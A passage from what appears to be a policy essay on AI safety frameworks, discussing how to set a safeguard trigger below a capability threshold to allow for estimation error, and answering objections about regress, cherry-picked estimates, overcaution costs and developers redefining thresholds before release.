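| A separate cut-off for each safeguard | Safeguards with very different costs | Requires many uncertain cost estimates |
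| Outside review | Vague wording and conflicts of interest | Slow, and depends on access |

### Objections

Critics may say that a margin only moves the problem. If a company acts from 1.54 instead of 2, an estimate of 1.55 leads to new safeguards but an estimate of 1.53 does not. Someone could then ask for a margin below 1.54, and another below that.

The regress stops at the trigger of 1.54 because that number applies to the estimated pace, which everyone can read from the report, and so needs no margin for error. Only the threshold of 2 applies to the true pace, which nobody knows exactly. Treatment still changes abruptly at 1.54, but a company just below it has only about a 5 per cent chance of being over the real threshold.

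A company could manipulate a trigger based on estimates. If its true pace were 2 and it could commission three independent estimates and report only the lowest, the chance of the reported estimate falling below 1.54 would rise from 5 to 14 per cent. The framework should therefore specify in advance how many estimates to commission and how to combine them.

Another worry is overcaution. With a trigger of 1.54, a company whose true pace is 1.5 would apply needless safeguards 43 per cent of the time. These safeguards could block legitimate research and slow defenders, and staff who have seen many false alarms may stop taking them seriously. Anthropic has also argued that if careful developers pause, less careful ones may take the lead.

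C should include these losses, and if they are large the cut-off should be higher. The argument about competitors applies much more to pauses and delays than to monitoring or better security, which do not require a company to fall behind. More precise tests, with half the spread, would also let a company keep the 5 per cent miss rate while reducing needless action at a true pace of 1.5 from 43 per cent to about 3 per cent.

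A harder objection to answer is that developers will redefine the threshold when they get close to it. A company that wants to release a model can choose a faster baseline period, decide that "meaningful" starts at 8 points, or lower its estimate of M. Each choice may be defensible on its own. Banning changes would prevent this but would also stop companies from correcting mistakes.

A compromise is to let a developer change the threshold only for models it has not yet started to test. If the developer discovers during testing that "meaningful" is unclear, it would apply the safeguards to that model and clarify the word for the next one. A harmless model could then get safeguards it doesn't need, but only for one release. For the first model under the new wording, an outside reviewer could apply both versions and publish both results to show whether the change affected the outcome.
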